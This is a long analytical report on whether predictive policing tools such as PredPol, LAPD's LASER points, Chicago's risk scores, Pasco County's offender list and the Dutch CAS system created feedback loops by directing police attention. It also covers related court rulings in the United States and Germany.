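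Piscataway received almost 9,600 drug-related forecasts in 828 days, or about a dozen a day. Many of its other forecasts were for drunk driving and traffic offences. Police create most records of such offences themselves, so the forecasts could have created an amplifying loop of the kind PredPol's makers said their product avoided. But officers may not have followed the maps. Thomas Mosier, the town's police chief, called the software "a useless tool" and did not recall any instruction about which crimes to leave out.

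HunchLab's creator, Robert Cheetham, told The Markup that the company tried to prevent a vicious cycle by evening out the number of forecasts each neighbourhood received. This should limit the feedback loop, since no neighbourhood can receive nearly all the patrols, however fast its recorded crime grows. But it doesn't correct the skew in the records, and where crime really is concentrated, it moves patrols away from victims.

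HunchLab's practice of varying its selections among high-scoring squares is a more promising fix. If the company stored each square's probability of selection, an analyst could use those probabilities to reweight officers' discoveries. This would not work for squares outside the high-scoring group, because they still had no chance of being selected.

PredPol did not adopt the racial-balance penalty that its founders tested on Indianapolis records. MacDonald said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the highest victimisation rates. That concern is reasonable if the records are accurate, but the company never gave the study to its police clients, who might have wanted to judge it themselves.

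### Whether officers went to the boxes

The reporters asked for "dosage" records, PredPol's term for the time officers spend in its boxes. Nearly every department refused, and many said they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access the data. Portage, Michigan, supplied two days of records, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough to analyse.

In 2021, The Markup reported that Plainfield's officers had responded to less than 2% of the forecasts, so few that the reporters suspected missing data. Police officials then said that the department had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, and that any overlap between police visits and forecasts was a coincidence. The Markup's later, final count was 129 visits for 23,760 forecasts, or about one in 180. Yet the company's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who said he trained more than 100 officers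 to patrol the forecast boxes. The department's Captain David Guarino could not explain the claim.

Other departments described a similar lack of interest. In West Springfield, Massachusetts, the police never passed the forecasts on to individual officers. Boone County used them for a general sense of where crime was happening, not for daily patrols. Of the departments that replied, only Decatur, Georgia, said the program helped its police decide where to patrol. Only 13 of the 38 agencies answered, and a department facing questions about racial bias has a reason to play down its use of the software. Officials in some cities said officers did drive to the boxes, and often did their paperwork there. An officer doing paperwork in a parked car might deter a thief but is unlikely to discover many crimes.

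The LAPD kept far more detailed records. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined PredPol's log for January 2019, which used the GPS positions of police vehicles and contained 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. By that month the department was using PredPol only for vehicle theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles.

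| Length of visit | Number of visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

Most of these visits were probably cars driving past. About a third of the boxes had three visits or fewer all month, and the two boxes where police spent the most time contained police facilities. Police spent a total of 1,293 hours in the boxes. Los Angeles averaged just over a thousand forecasts a day in The Markup's data, so police were present for about two and a half minutes per forecast.

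The LAPD's January 2019 log shows much less patrol time than the trial that Mohler and colleagues ran. They estimated 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, at about one crime prevented per 1,000 minutes of patrol, which implies more than 4,000 minutes per division per week. The log's average across the LAPD's 21 divisions is about 830 minutes per week. Even if the trial's estimate of deterrence is right, that much patrol would have prevented less than one crime per division per week, and officers would have had little time to discover any.

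The few long visits matter most to a feedback loop, and they are the hardest to interpret. On some of them, officers went to the box because a radio call had reported a crime there. A simple comparison would therefore show more recorded crime where police stayed longer, even if their presence added nothing to the records.

The inspector general could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime, mainly because the department's two systems for measuring patrol time gave very different totals. In one, officers entered a code when they arrived at a box and had to remember to cancel it when they left. The other tracked vehicles automatically. In the Devonshire area, the officers' codes added up to 3,877 hours, while the automatic system recorded 901. In Harbor, the codes added up to 9 hours and the automatic system recorded 373. Citywide patrol time rose 41% between 2017 and 2018 according to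 the codes, while vehicle crime fell 3%, but the hours are too unreliable for the comparison to show much. The inspector general recommended that the department reconcile the two systems and seek opportunities for independent evaluations.

Seven months later, LAPD leaders announced changes to the program, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The department, PredPol's original partner, dropped the software in April 2020, after using it for about eight years without finding out whether it worked. The police chief, Michel Moore, gave the cost as the reason, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

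### How accurate the forecasts were in Plainfield

Plainfield was a good place to test accuracy because officers almost never followed the map, so patrols could do little to prevent the predicted crimes or add to the records.

The Markup examined the 23,631 forecasts from 25 February to 18 December 2018 that had no matching visit. It counted a forecast as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type inside the box during its shift of about 11 hours. Because PredPol's box positions were imprecise, the reporters used boxes 600 feet across instead of 500. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

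The software could not have scored much higher than this, because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the forecast types in that period, against about 80 forecasts a day. If each crime had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%, though shifts overlapped, so a single crime could match more than one. A more informative measure is the share of crimes that the software anticipated, which was 34 of the 336, or 10%.

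PredPol's robbery and assault forecasts for Plainfield were more accurate than The Markup suggested when it judged the results slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for around 465 boxes of the size The Markup used. If PredPol had spread its 5,722 unvisited robbery and assault forecasts evenly across the city and the hours of the day, about three would have been correct, but 32 were. For burglary, an even spread would have produced about four correct forecasts, and the software correctly anticipated eight burglaries. The forecasts therefore contained information about where people would report robberies and assaults, but much less about burglary, the offence whose repeat pattern inspired the formula.

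Ana Lalley, Elgin's police chief, wrote in a 2019 master's thesis that many officers believed their own knowledge of local crime led them to predictions similar to the software's. PredPol responded to Elgin's concerns by saying that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

### Ten years of the Dutch system

The Dutch police built their own place-based tool, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), and began using it in 2015. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the method. CAS divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted the crimes of a given type in and around it over 12 weeks, and the known suspects for that type of crime who lived nearby. A logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no event, turned these counts into a forecast.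 Staff combined the forecast map with other police information before recommending where to send officers.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine passed every basic test. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), also by the court, lists the police algorithm, CAS, among those that fell short on several counts. In Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), a published exchange between two members of parliament and the justice minister, the members asked whether the police had checked CAS too little for anyone to rule out discriminatory selection criteria. The minister later objected, in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that auditors could not test CAS against general data-protection law because a separate law on police data governed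 it. The minister may be right about the law, but the objection does not address whether the forecasts were skewed.

The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025. The following March, the justice minister answered questions about a newspaper report that they had dropped it quietly. According to Van Weel (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, CAS had helped several police teams, but its exact operational value was unclear and it no longer met current standards. The police decided that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth.

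Van Weel responded to the concern about feedback mainly as PredPol's makers had, by saying that the data came from crimes reported by citizens and businesses. Until 2022 the system also used neighbourhood statistics, such as income and age. Van Weel did not mention the count of known suspects, which the register lists as an input. People become known suspects only when police identify them, so this input depends on police work even if every crime report comes from a victim. It could also carry feedback between neighbourhoods, since an officer who catches a burglar in one may raise the score of another, where the burglar lives. Because the counts covered only 12 weeks, any drift could have happened quickly, as in the urn that discards its old records.

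Van Weel accepted that CAS's results may have led police to watch some neighbourhoods more closely, but gave no figures. *Predictive policing*, the Dutch police academy's evaluation of the national pilot, had warned that the results of even a good forecast depend entirely on what police do with it.

### What came after PredPol

By the time of the 2021 investigation, only 15 of the 38 American departments were still PredPol customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that had bought HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's forecasting code.

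Forecasting has since become one feature of larger products, which makes it harder to study. In 2022, Geolitica offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic daily patrol guidance. San Ramon chose the cheapest. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies these tools, predicted in 2021 that big companies would keep selling such forecasts to police without calling them predictive policing.

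Newark, New Jersey, used crime forecasts in a way that largely avoids the feedback loop. Its analysts combined crime records with data on land use and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Old records could still skew the forecasts, but these projects, unlike patrols, would not add to the skew through crimes that officers discover and report.

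### The missing patrol logs

Elgin's experience and the PredPol feeds confirm that records created by police entered later forecasts. The Plainfield and Los Angeles logs suggest that the forecasts seldom kept officers in a box for long, at least in those two cities. None of these records can show whether a visit changed what police recorded. To find out, researchers would need a list of the forecasts, a reliable log of patrols, and a note on each crime report of whether an officer or a member of the public started it. Plainfield's reports lacked that note. To detect drift from actual crime, researchers would also need repeated victim surveys in the same neighbourhoods.

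The smaller the effect of police visits on crime reports, the more data a study needs to detect it. Suppose a box without a visit has a 0.5% chance of producing a crime report during a shift, close to the rate in Plainfield. If a visit raised that chance by 75%, as in the Baltimore simulation, a study would need about 8,000 visited boxes, and as many similar unvisited ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would need about 86,000 of each for the 20% increase in the Oakland simulation, and nearly 600,000 of each for the 7.5% increase that the national averages imply. Plainfield had 129 visited boxes. The 5.9 million forecasts on PredPol's server might have been enough to detect even the smallest of these effects if the departments had released the matching patrol logs.

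## Lists of people on which police contact raised the score

It can be much easier to see whether police activity adds to the records with lists of people than with crime maps, where researchers would need thousands of logged patrols to find out. An officer who stops someone may fill in a card naming them, and at least one police department gave people points for such cards. Under that rule, police contact raises the score by design, and the open question is whether being on the list led to more contact.

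### Points for being stopped in Los Angeles

Alongside PredPol, the LAPD ran Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), a federally funded programme against gun and gang violence. It began in the Newton area in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas by the time the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reviewed it in 2019. The programme marked zones on a map and also ranked people, through a component called the Chronic Offender Program.

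Analysts in each area were supposed to read arrest reports, investigation reports and field interview cards every day to find people connected with violence or guns. Officers fill in a field interview card after stopping or talking to someone, whether or not there was an offence. The analysts gave each person points and put the twelve people with the highest totals on the area's list.

| Reason for points | Original scheme | From 2017 |
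|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Handgun or other gun | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contact" | 1 for each in the last two years | 1 for each in the last two years |

Officers received a bulletin on each listed person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. The approved bulletin carried a warning that it was not in itself a reason to detain anyone. But under the department's guidance, officers who saw a listed person could "stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate". If every field interview earned a point, following that guidance would raise the person's score.

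Sarah Brayne studied the department for two and a half years and, in results published in 2017, described officers who understood the scheme this way. One said it gave them a reason to fill in a card on the same man every day instead of waiting two weeks: "It's one point for every police contact." When Brayne asked an officer for examples of why he stopped people with high totals, he suggested jaywalking one day and failing to signal the next, and added, "So that's two points." Brayne concludes that field interviews were both a cause and a consequence of high scores.

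Department staff told the inspector general that a "quality police contact" meant a card describing an incident that involved a gun, though none of the documents the department supplied defined the term. By that definition, the jaywalking and signalling stops would add no points, and most of the loop would disappear. Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas magazine, gives only Brayne's version, in which every stop recorded on a card adds a point.

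The department's database suggests that some areas did count ordinary stops. Several people in it had between 20 and 45 contact points. Under the staff's definition, 45 points would mean a gun-related card every 16 days for two years, yet about half the people with detailed records had no gun-related arrests. Some of these totals may be mistakes, since the inspector general found other points that were too high or too low. Brayne's account of the points also comes from one high-crime division, and other areas may have followed the narrower rule.

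### One man's score

A hypothetical man on probation with an old robbery on his record gets 10 points under the original scheme. Officers normally fill in two cards a year on him, so the four from the last two years bring his total to 14. The twelfth person on his area's list has 16.

| What happens | Cards in the last two years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 4 | 14 |
| An officer stops him for jaywalking | 5 | 15 |
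| An officer stops him for not signalling | 6 | 16 |
| An officer questions him on a street corner | 7 | 17, which puts him on the list |
| Officers fill in one card a month for two years | 24 | 34 |

A second man with the same record and habits, who happened not to be stopped those three times, still has a score of 14. The 20-point gap equals the points for four violent-crime arrests under the 2017 rules, although neither man has been violent in the meantime.

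Cards expire after two years, so at a steady $c$ cards a year the score levels off at $10 + 2c$. It falls slowly, too. If police went back to two cards a year, the first man's score would take almost 22 months to drop to 16. The cutoff would probably have moved by then, because the list is a ranking. If officers stop everyone on it more often, the whole list gains points, and a newly dangerous person needs a much higher score to displace anyone.

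The result depends on the assumption of one card a month and on the definition of a quality contact. If only gun-related cards count and this man has none, he stays at 10 and never reaches the list.

### How the areas used the list

In some areas, the score did not determine who was listed. The inspector general visited eight areas that had used LASER for more than two years. Five chose people from officers' informal suggestions, and two did not use the points at all. Three areas calculated the points only after choosing someone, because they needed a figure for the database. Of the 637 people in that database, 112 had zero points.

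Even without a working score, police contact could have helped put someone on the list, because an officer who keeps stopping the same man is more likely to suggest his name. That would also be a feedback loop, but it would run through officers' memories instead of a formula.

Follow-up was just as uneven. One area told patrol officers to try to contact listed people every day, while two did nothing. Another area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person, and later versions advised them to develop "reasonable suspicion to do so". Across the city, the database held 2,250 updates on listed people. About a third were arrests and 14% were stops, but the inspector general usually could not tell whether LASER had prompted them. Another 20% were attempts to make contact, including probation and parole checks, and officers failed to find the person in about 70% of these. Nearly a third of listed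 people had no updates.

The database also lacked the dates on which people joined or left the list, so nobody could compare how often police stopped them before and after they were listed. The evidence on LASER includes a written rule and officers' accounts of applying it, but no measurement of how much extra police contact the list caused.

The department suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018 and drafted a replacement that no longer gave points for gang membership or police contact. It then announced that it would stop collecting information on the people it considered most likely to commit crimes, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

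### What entered Chicago's scores

Chicago has the measurement that Los Angeles lacks, but its scores did not count contact cards. The Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the city's model between 2012 and 2019. The police department called the first five the Strategic Subject List and the sixth the Crime and Victimization Risk Model.

Version 1 predicted who would be murdered. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes a model with only two inputs. The first was the number of times police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. The second was the number of indirect links to such victims, through a third person who had been arrested with both. The model looked back five years and gave more weight to recent arrests. Stopping someone on the street would not change this score, and neither would arresting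 that person alone.

Later versions predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. Training material for version 3 listed arrests alongside other people involved in shootings as an input, but version 5 had dropped it. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the last two versions used these:

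| Input | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Times shot | Yes | Yes |
| Times a victim of aggravated battery or assault | Yes | Yes |
| Age at latest arrest | Yes | Yes |
| Trend in involvement in crime incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests for unlawful use of a weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Violent incidents as the person arrested | Yes | Yes |
| Drug arrests | Yes | No |
| Gang affiliation | Yes | No |

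Version 6 removed drug arrests and gang affiliation, the two inputs that depended most on police decisions.

Police attention also determined who had a score. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received one, which meant 399,412 people in July 2018. Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score, because the department had no identifying number for victims.

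### What happened to the 426 people listed in 2013

On 26 March 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on the first list and sent it to district commanders. The commanders received little advice on what to do with it, and most told officers to make contact with the people listed. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation followed those people for a year.

The department would not choose people for the list at random. Each district was to list its own top 20 scorers, so people from quieter districts could be listed with lower scores, and headquarters staff then removed some people and added others. Many unlisted people therefore had scores as high as listed ones. The researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in score, age, past arrests and earlier police contact.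 After weighting, this group carried as much statistical information as 273 people.

| Outcome in the following year | Listed people relative to the comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one contact card | 1.48 | 1.11 to 1.98 |
| Any interaction with police | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.81 |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.61 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Being on the list led to more contact with police, although Saunders and colleagues note that officers may have recorded more of their encounters with listed people rather than having more encounters. Either would have the same effect on a score that gives points for cards. Listed people averaged 8.6 cards in the year, but the ratio of 1.48 compares people's chances of having any card, not the number of cards they had, so it can't be converted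 into points under the Los Angeles rule.

The evidence on arrests is weaker. The estimate for all arrests is compatible with both no change and a 60% rise. The rise in shooting arrests is based on nine listed people and five in the matched group. It was the only significant result among the five gun-violence outcomes the researchers tested.

If the rise is real, the list might have provoked shootings or helped police make arrests for them. Saunders and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because Chicago police told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The dates of the shootings might have shown which explanation was right, but they were missing for four of the nine. In a further analysis, the extra police contact explained very little of the rise.

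Police used the list to find suspects, which was odd because the score predicted who would be killed. This did not protect the people on the list, who were about as likely to be shot or murdered as the comparison group. Only three of the 405 people murdered in the city that year were on the list.

### Did the arrests raise later scores?

Saunders and colleagues tested whether Chicago's list changed what police did to people, but not whether those actions changed the next list. The extra contact cards could not have done so, because cards were not an input to version 1, 5 or 6. Los Angeles did give points for contact, but it did not measure how much its list increased contact.

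Version 5 counted violent incidents in which the person was arrested, so an arrest that police made because someone was on the 2013 list could have raised that person's score a few years later. The Chicago Office of Inspector General criticised the models for counting arrests even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person, which meant that a mistaken arrest could leave someone with a higher score.

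A new arrest could raise a person's score only when someone recalculated the scores, and nobody did so between August 2016 and January 2019. Before August 2016, the formula changed repeatedly, so a person's score could rise or fall without any new arrest. Neither evaluation traces a listed person from an arrest to a later score.

Some arrests might have lowered a person's score. Younger people scored higher, and the model used their age at their latest arrest. If police arrested a man at 19 and next arrested him at 27, for trespassing, the model would use 27 instead of 19, which on its own would lower his score. The trend in his involvement in crime could still raise it.

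The list could also make the model look more accurate than it was. The Illinois Institute of Technology reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. If the data counted people as offenders once police arrested them, and police searched the list for suspects, some predictions would count as correct because the list had led police to make the arrests. The data would also omit unlisted gunmen who were never arrested, so the model's failure to flag them would not count as an error.

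The department ended the programme in November 2019. By then police were using the scores for much more than the outreach visits many commanders thought they were meant for. The scores had appeared in arrest reports since 2015, and KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police used them to choose people for targeted busts.

### Home checks in Pasco County

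The evidence that a list directed police attention is far better for Pasco County, Florida. The sheriff's office ranked people it called prolific offenders and sent deputies to their homes, a practice that residents later challenged in court. The office's 2018 manual is an exhibit to the *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), in which CAIR Florida, a civil rights group, sought data on the people listed.

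To qualify, a person of any age needed at least two arrests for offences such as burglary, car theft, robbery or aggravated assault. The office then scored the person's arrests and suspected offences over three years. Arrests counted even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Gang affiliation, breaking probation, missing a court date and appearing repeatedly in crime reports, even as a witness or victim, raised the score. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*, a computer produced a new pool every three months, and analysts went through it by hand to choose 100 people.

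The newspaper found that the lists had covered almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Dispatch logs recorded more than 12,500 checks from September 2015, or roughly a dozen per person. Deputies went to the home of 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki at least 21 times in about four months, although his only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend almost a year earlier. His mother had to pay $100 after deputies ticketed her for a missing house number and a broken-down car.

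Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said that when families would not cooperate, his team looked for violations such as long grass, and that unpaid fines sometimes led to arrest warrants. Rodgers was suing the sheriff's office at the time, but body-camera video and citation forms support much of the newspaper's account. Two of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed had no complaints and appreciated the help with their children.

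Whether a check could raise a score depends on its result:

- **An arrest of the listed person** could count, even if it led to no conviction.
- **A missed court date** could add weight, so a citation for long grass might eventually raise the score of the person who received it.
- **A citation to a parent** would not raise the score of a listed child.
- **A conversation at the door** would probably add nothing unless it produced a crime report, though notes from it could influence the analysts who made the final choice.

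Deputies also recorded information about relatives and friends, which could draw more people into the system, but the requirement for two serious arrests limited this. Robert Jones, the father of one teenage target, was arrested three times after deputies began coming to his house. The charges were contributing to the delinquency of a minor, resisting an officer, missing a hearing over a citation, possessing marijuana and child neglect. None of these offences would have qualified him for the ranking.

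A higher score also could not matter right away. CAIR Florida says that people selected for the list stayed in the programme for at least two years. During that time the visits would continue whatever happened to the score. Deputies told Dalanea Taylor, who had been out of prison for nine months without another arrest, that they would keep checking on her for a "couple of years".

The rules therefore allowed the results of police attention to feed back into the score, and that attention was intense, according to the logs. But neither the manual nor the newspaper's investigation tracks anyone's score before and after the checks, so the size of any loop is unknown. The sheriff's office defended the programme by pointing to a fall in property crime. The Tampa Bay Times found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco.

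### Scores without learning

An analyst could have calculated a LASER score by hand. The weights stayed the same whatever happened to the people on the list, until the department changed them in 2017. Pasco's office also wrote its own formula, and analysts made the final choice. Chicago's system was closer to machine learning because its builders fitted version 1 to data on past homicides, though the department then changed the resulting list manually.

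In the LASER feedback loop, people decided that being stopped by police was a sign of danger, and other people made the stops. It would therefore be misleading to call the loop a case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal. The scheme shows that a bad proxy can reinforce itself without any learning or optimisation by software. Brayne likewise regards the points as mostly a numerical version of older police practice.

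Incentives that didn't depend on software also mattered in Pasco. Chris Starnes, a former lieutenant who was also suing the office, said that superiors wanted to know at the end of every shift how many checks each squad had done. A former captain said that deputies who did too few could lose special assignments. This pressure gave squads a reason to keep knocking on the door of someone who was staying out of trouble.

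Replacing the hand-written rule with a trained model could have made the Los Angeles scheme better or worse, depending on what the model predicted. Police usually learn about shootings regardless of where they patrol, so a model trained to predict who would be shot might have found that cards from jaywalking stops were poor predictors and given them almost no weight. The hand-written rule kept adding one point for each card. A model trained to predict who would be stopped next would probably have given the cards a great deal of weight, because officers were already looking for the people who had the most of them.

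## Court cases and legal rules

None of the records from Los Angeles, Chicago or Pasco County show a listed person's score both before and after police attention. Lawsuits could in principle produce such records, because courts can order police to hand over emails, manuals and video and can question officers under oath. But in the main cases about predictive policing, judges had to decide whether police could lawfully visit a home, stop a pedestrian or search a database, and none of the judges measured whether police attention changed later forecasts.

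### What the Pasco sheriff conceded

In March 2021, four residents of Pasco County sued the sheriff in federal court with the help of the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm. One had been on the sheriff's list of prolific offenders, and the other three were parents of listed children, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). The firm's announcement (Institute for Justice, 2021) lists claims under three amendments to the US Constitution: the First, which protects the right to associate with others, including family; the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures; and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process.

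That August, Judge Steven Merryday refused to dismiss the suit, according to the Institute for Justice's *Pasco Families Win Round One in Lawsuit Challenging Predictive Policing Program* (2021). A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks only whether it describes a violation of the law, so the decision is not evidence that the account was accurate.

The Pasco County sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). It settled on 4 December 2024, just before a three-week trial. Deputies may knock on a door like any member of the public, but according to Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), the office conceded that its checks at the plaintiffs' homes "exceeded that implied license" and violated the Fourth Amendment. It also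 conceded that the checks "directly and substantially interfered with the Plaintiffs' right of intimate association" and interfered with their liberty without due process.

A Florida sheriffs' risk fund paid the plaintiffs $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The Pasco County Sheriff's Office promised never to revive the programme, and the federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement. The office told Reason in a statement that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe".

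These concessions are good evidence of what deputies did, because the sheriff had fought the case for more than three years and had no reason to exaggerate. They are weak evidence of a feedback loop, because the visits would have been just as unlawful if the office had chosen the names at random or if no visit had ever changed anyone's score.

The files the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained are more informative than the settlement. In one body-camera video, a deputy tells a plaintiff that deputies are citing her because her son is on the list. This is direct evidence that the list drew police attention, which created new records, although citations to parents did not count towards a child's score.

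Arrests of listed people could have affected their scores. In FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, Robert Jones says that deputies came to his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. The station reports that they arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones six times, although the Tampa Bay Times had counted three arrests of Jones. If some of the son's arrests were for offences that counted towards the score, and deputies made them only because he was on the list, the programme itself would have raised his score. A trial could have examined each of those arrests, but the settlement ended the case first.

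The lawyers also found an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Another deputy's performance review said his main achievement was helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses. Anyone who left the county would have stopped adding to its arrest records, so this policy could also have removed people from the feedback loop.

Pasco's office separately flagged school pupils as "at risk". The criteria included one D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, and having been the victim of a personal crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*. Schools record grades and absences, so deputies' visits would affect them only indirectly, if at all.

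### A stop in Richmond

In *United States v. Curry* (2020), Fourth Circuit judges argued with each other about feedback in crime forecasts, but their disagreement did not decide the case.

On the evening of 8 September 2017, four police officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard five or six gunshots near Creighton Court, a public housing complex. They drove towards the sound and arrived about 35 seconds later. Between five and eight men were walking across a dark field. The officers had no description of a suspect, but they stopped several of the men and told them to show their hands and waistbands. One of them, Billy Curry, did not fully lift his shirt. After a struggle, the officers found a revolver on the ground, and prosecutors charged Curry with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon.

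The government conceded that the officers had no reason to suspect Curry in particular but argued that the emergency justified stopping him. The full court disagreed, nine to six, and kept the gun out of evidence. The majority said that police who stop people without individual suspicion in an emergency need specific information about a known crime and a confined area to search, and that these officers had neither.

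Judge Wilkinson's dissent brought predictive policing into the case. He wrote that the officers arrived so quickly because Richmond sent patrols to likely hot spots, and he called the ruling "a gut-punch to predictive policing". Chief Judge Gregory replied that police could still use forecasts to decide where to patrol, and that the ruling restricted only what they did to people once they arrived. Judge Thacker called predictive policing "little more than racial profiling writ large" and argued that biased records would produce biased forecasts.

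Judge Wynn described the feedback loop by quoting the law professor Elizabeth Joh. According to Joh, police who follow the forecasts "produce even more data that appear to confirm what the algorithm has predicted". *Case Brief* (2021), in the North Carolina Law Review, notes that the four concurring opinions were largely attacks on the dissents.

The judges cited little evidence about the feedback loop. The passage from Joh describes how a loop could work but contains no measurements, and Wynn concluded only that algorithms may "potentially confirm (or reinforce)" what police already believe. Thacker cited a statement by 17 civil rights and technology organisations, and also cited the Los Angeles inspector general's failure to establish whether the LAPD's software reduced crime. That failure is not evidence of whether the software amplified bias.

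Wilkinson cited evidence about crime prevention. One source credited Richmond's software with a 21% fall in major crime between 2005 and 2006, but without a comparison city, that figure can't separate the software's effect from other changes. Another source counted 20 significant reductions in crime among 25 tests of hot-spot policing. This is better evidence that patrols prevent crime and so might damp a feedback loop, but it concerns extra policing in high-crime places, regardless of how police choose them.

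Richmond's software may not have affected the stop. The officers were in Creighton Court because six shootings and two homicides had occurred there in three months. Police learn of nearly all homicides regardless of where they patrol, so a feedback loop is unlikely to explain the homicide count. The trial judge based the findings on testimony about the stop and on body-camera video, which could not show how patrols affected later forecasts.

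Wynn also warned against basing constitutional decisions on social science, which judges have little training to assess. That is a good reason not to treat the opinions' claims about predictive policing, including Wynn's own, as findings of fact.

### Linked police databases in Germany

Germany's highest court considered automated police analysis in more depth. Hesse's police used Gotham, from the American company Palantir, to search previously separate databases in about 14,000 cases a year. The software did not produce daily crime forecasts. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had never used it.

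On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that Hesse and Hamburg had given police too much freedom to run automated data searches as a precaution, before any identifiable danger existed. The court based its ruling on the right to informational self-determination, which is people's right to control the use of their personal data. It struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until September 2023 while the state wrote a new one.

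The judgment ties the severity of an intrusion to the data and methods that police use. Software that only locates dangerous places generally intrudes less, and software that rates how dangerous an individual is intrudes particularly severely. This ranking makes sense for privacy, but it doesn't match how strong the feedback loop is. A map built from drug arrests could amplify itself even though it names nobody. A score based on how often a person has been shot would intrude much more, but patrols could not easily inflate it.

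The court treated self-learning systems, which revise their own profiles from data, as a special danger because people may become unable to check how the systems reach their results. Police may use them only with special procedural safeguards. A law that allows precautionary searches under less strict conditions must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

The court also recognised that automation could reduce discrimination but "harbours specific risks of amplifying discrimination". It treated this risk as a reason for caution and did not measure any amplification in Hesse. It did not examine whether existing safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not made a sufficient case on that point.

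According to the judgment, Hesse's platform automatically copied new data from three police databases at regular intervals. If a search led police to investigate someone, records from that investigation could therefore appear in later searches. To show that this created a feedback loop by making further investigation more likely, someone would need to follow the same people over several searches, and the judgment contains no such data.

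Legislators responded to the ruling with a wave of federal and state laws creating new powers, which Bäuerle (2026) describes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Bäuerle notes that the court had asked for tighter rules, not an end to automated analysis. GFF, the Berlin civil rights organisation behind the 2023 case, lists its later complaints in *Information and resources on automated data analysis*.

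| State law | Complaint filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | October 2022 | The court declined to hear it in February 2026, after the state had amended the law |
| Hesse, as revised in 2023 | June 2024 | Pending |
| Bavaria | July 2025 | Pending |

Hesse's revised law was still before the court on 1 December 2026, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026). That case may bear more directly on feedback. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), submitted for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, addresses how far anyone can audit the software and the use of police data to train AI.

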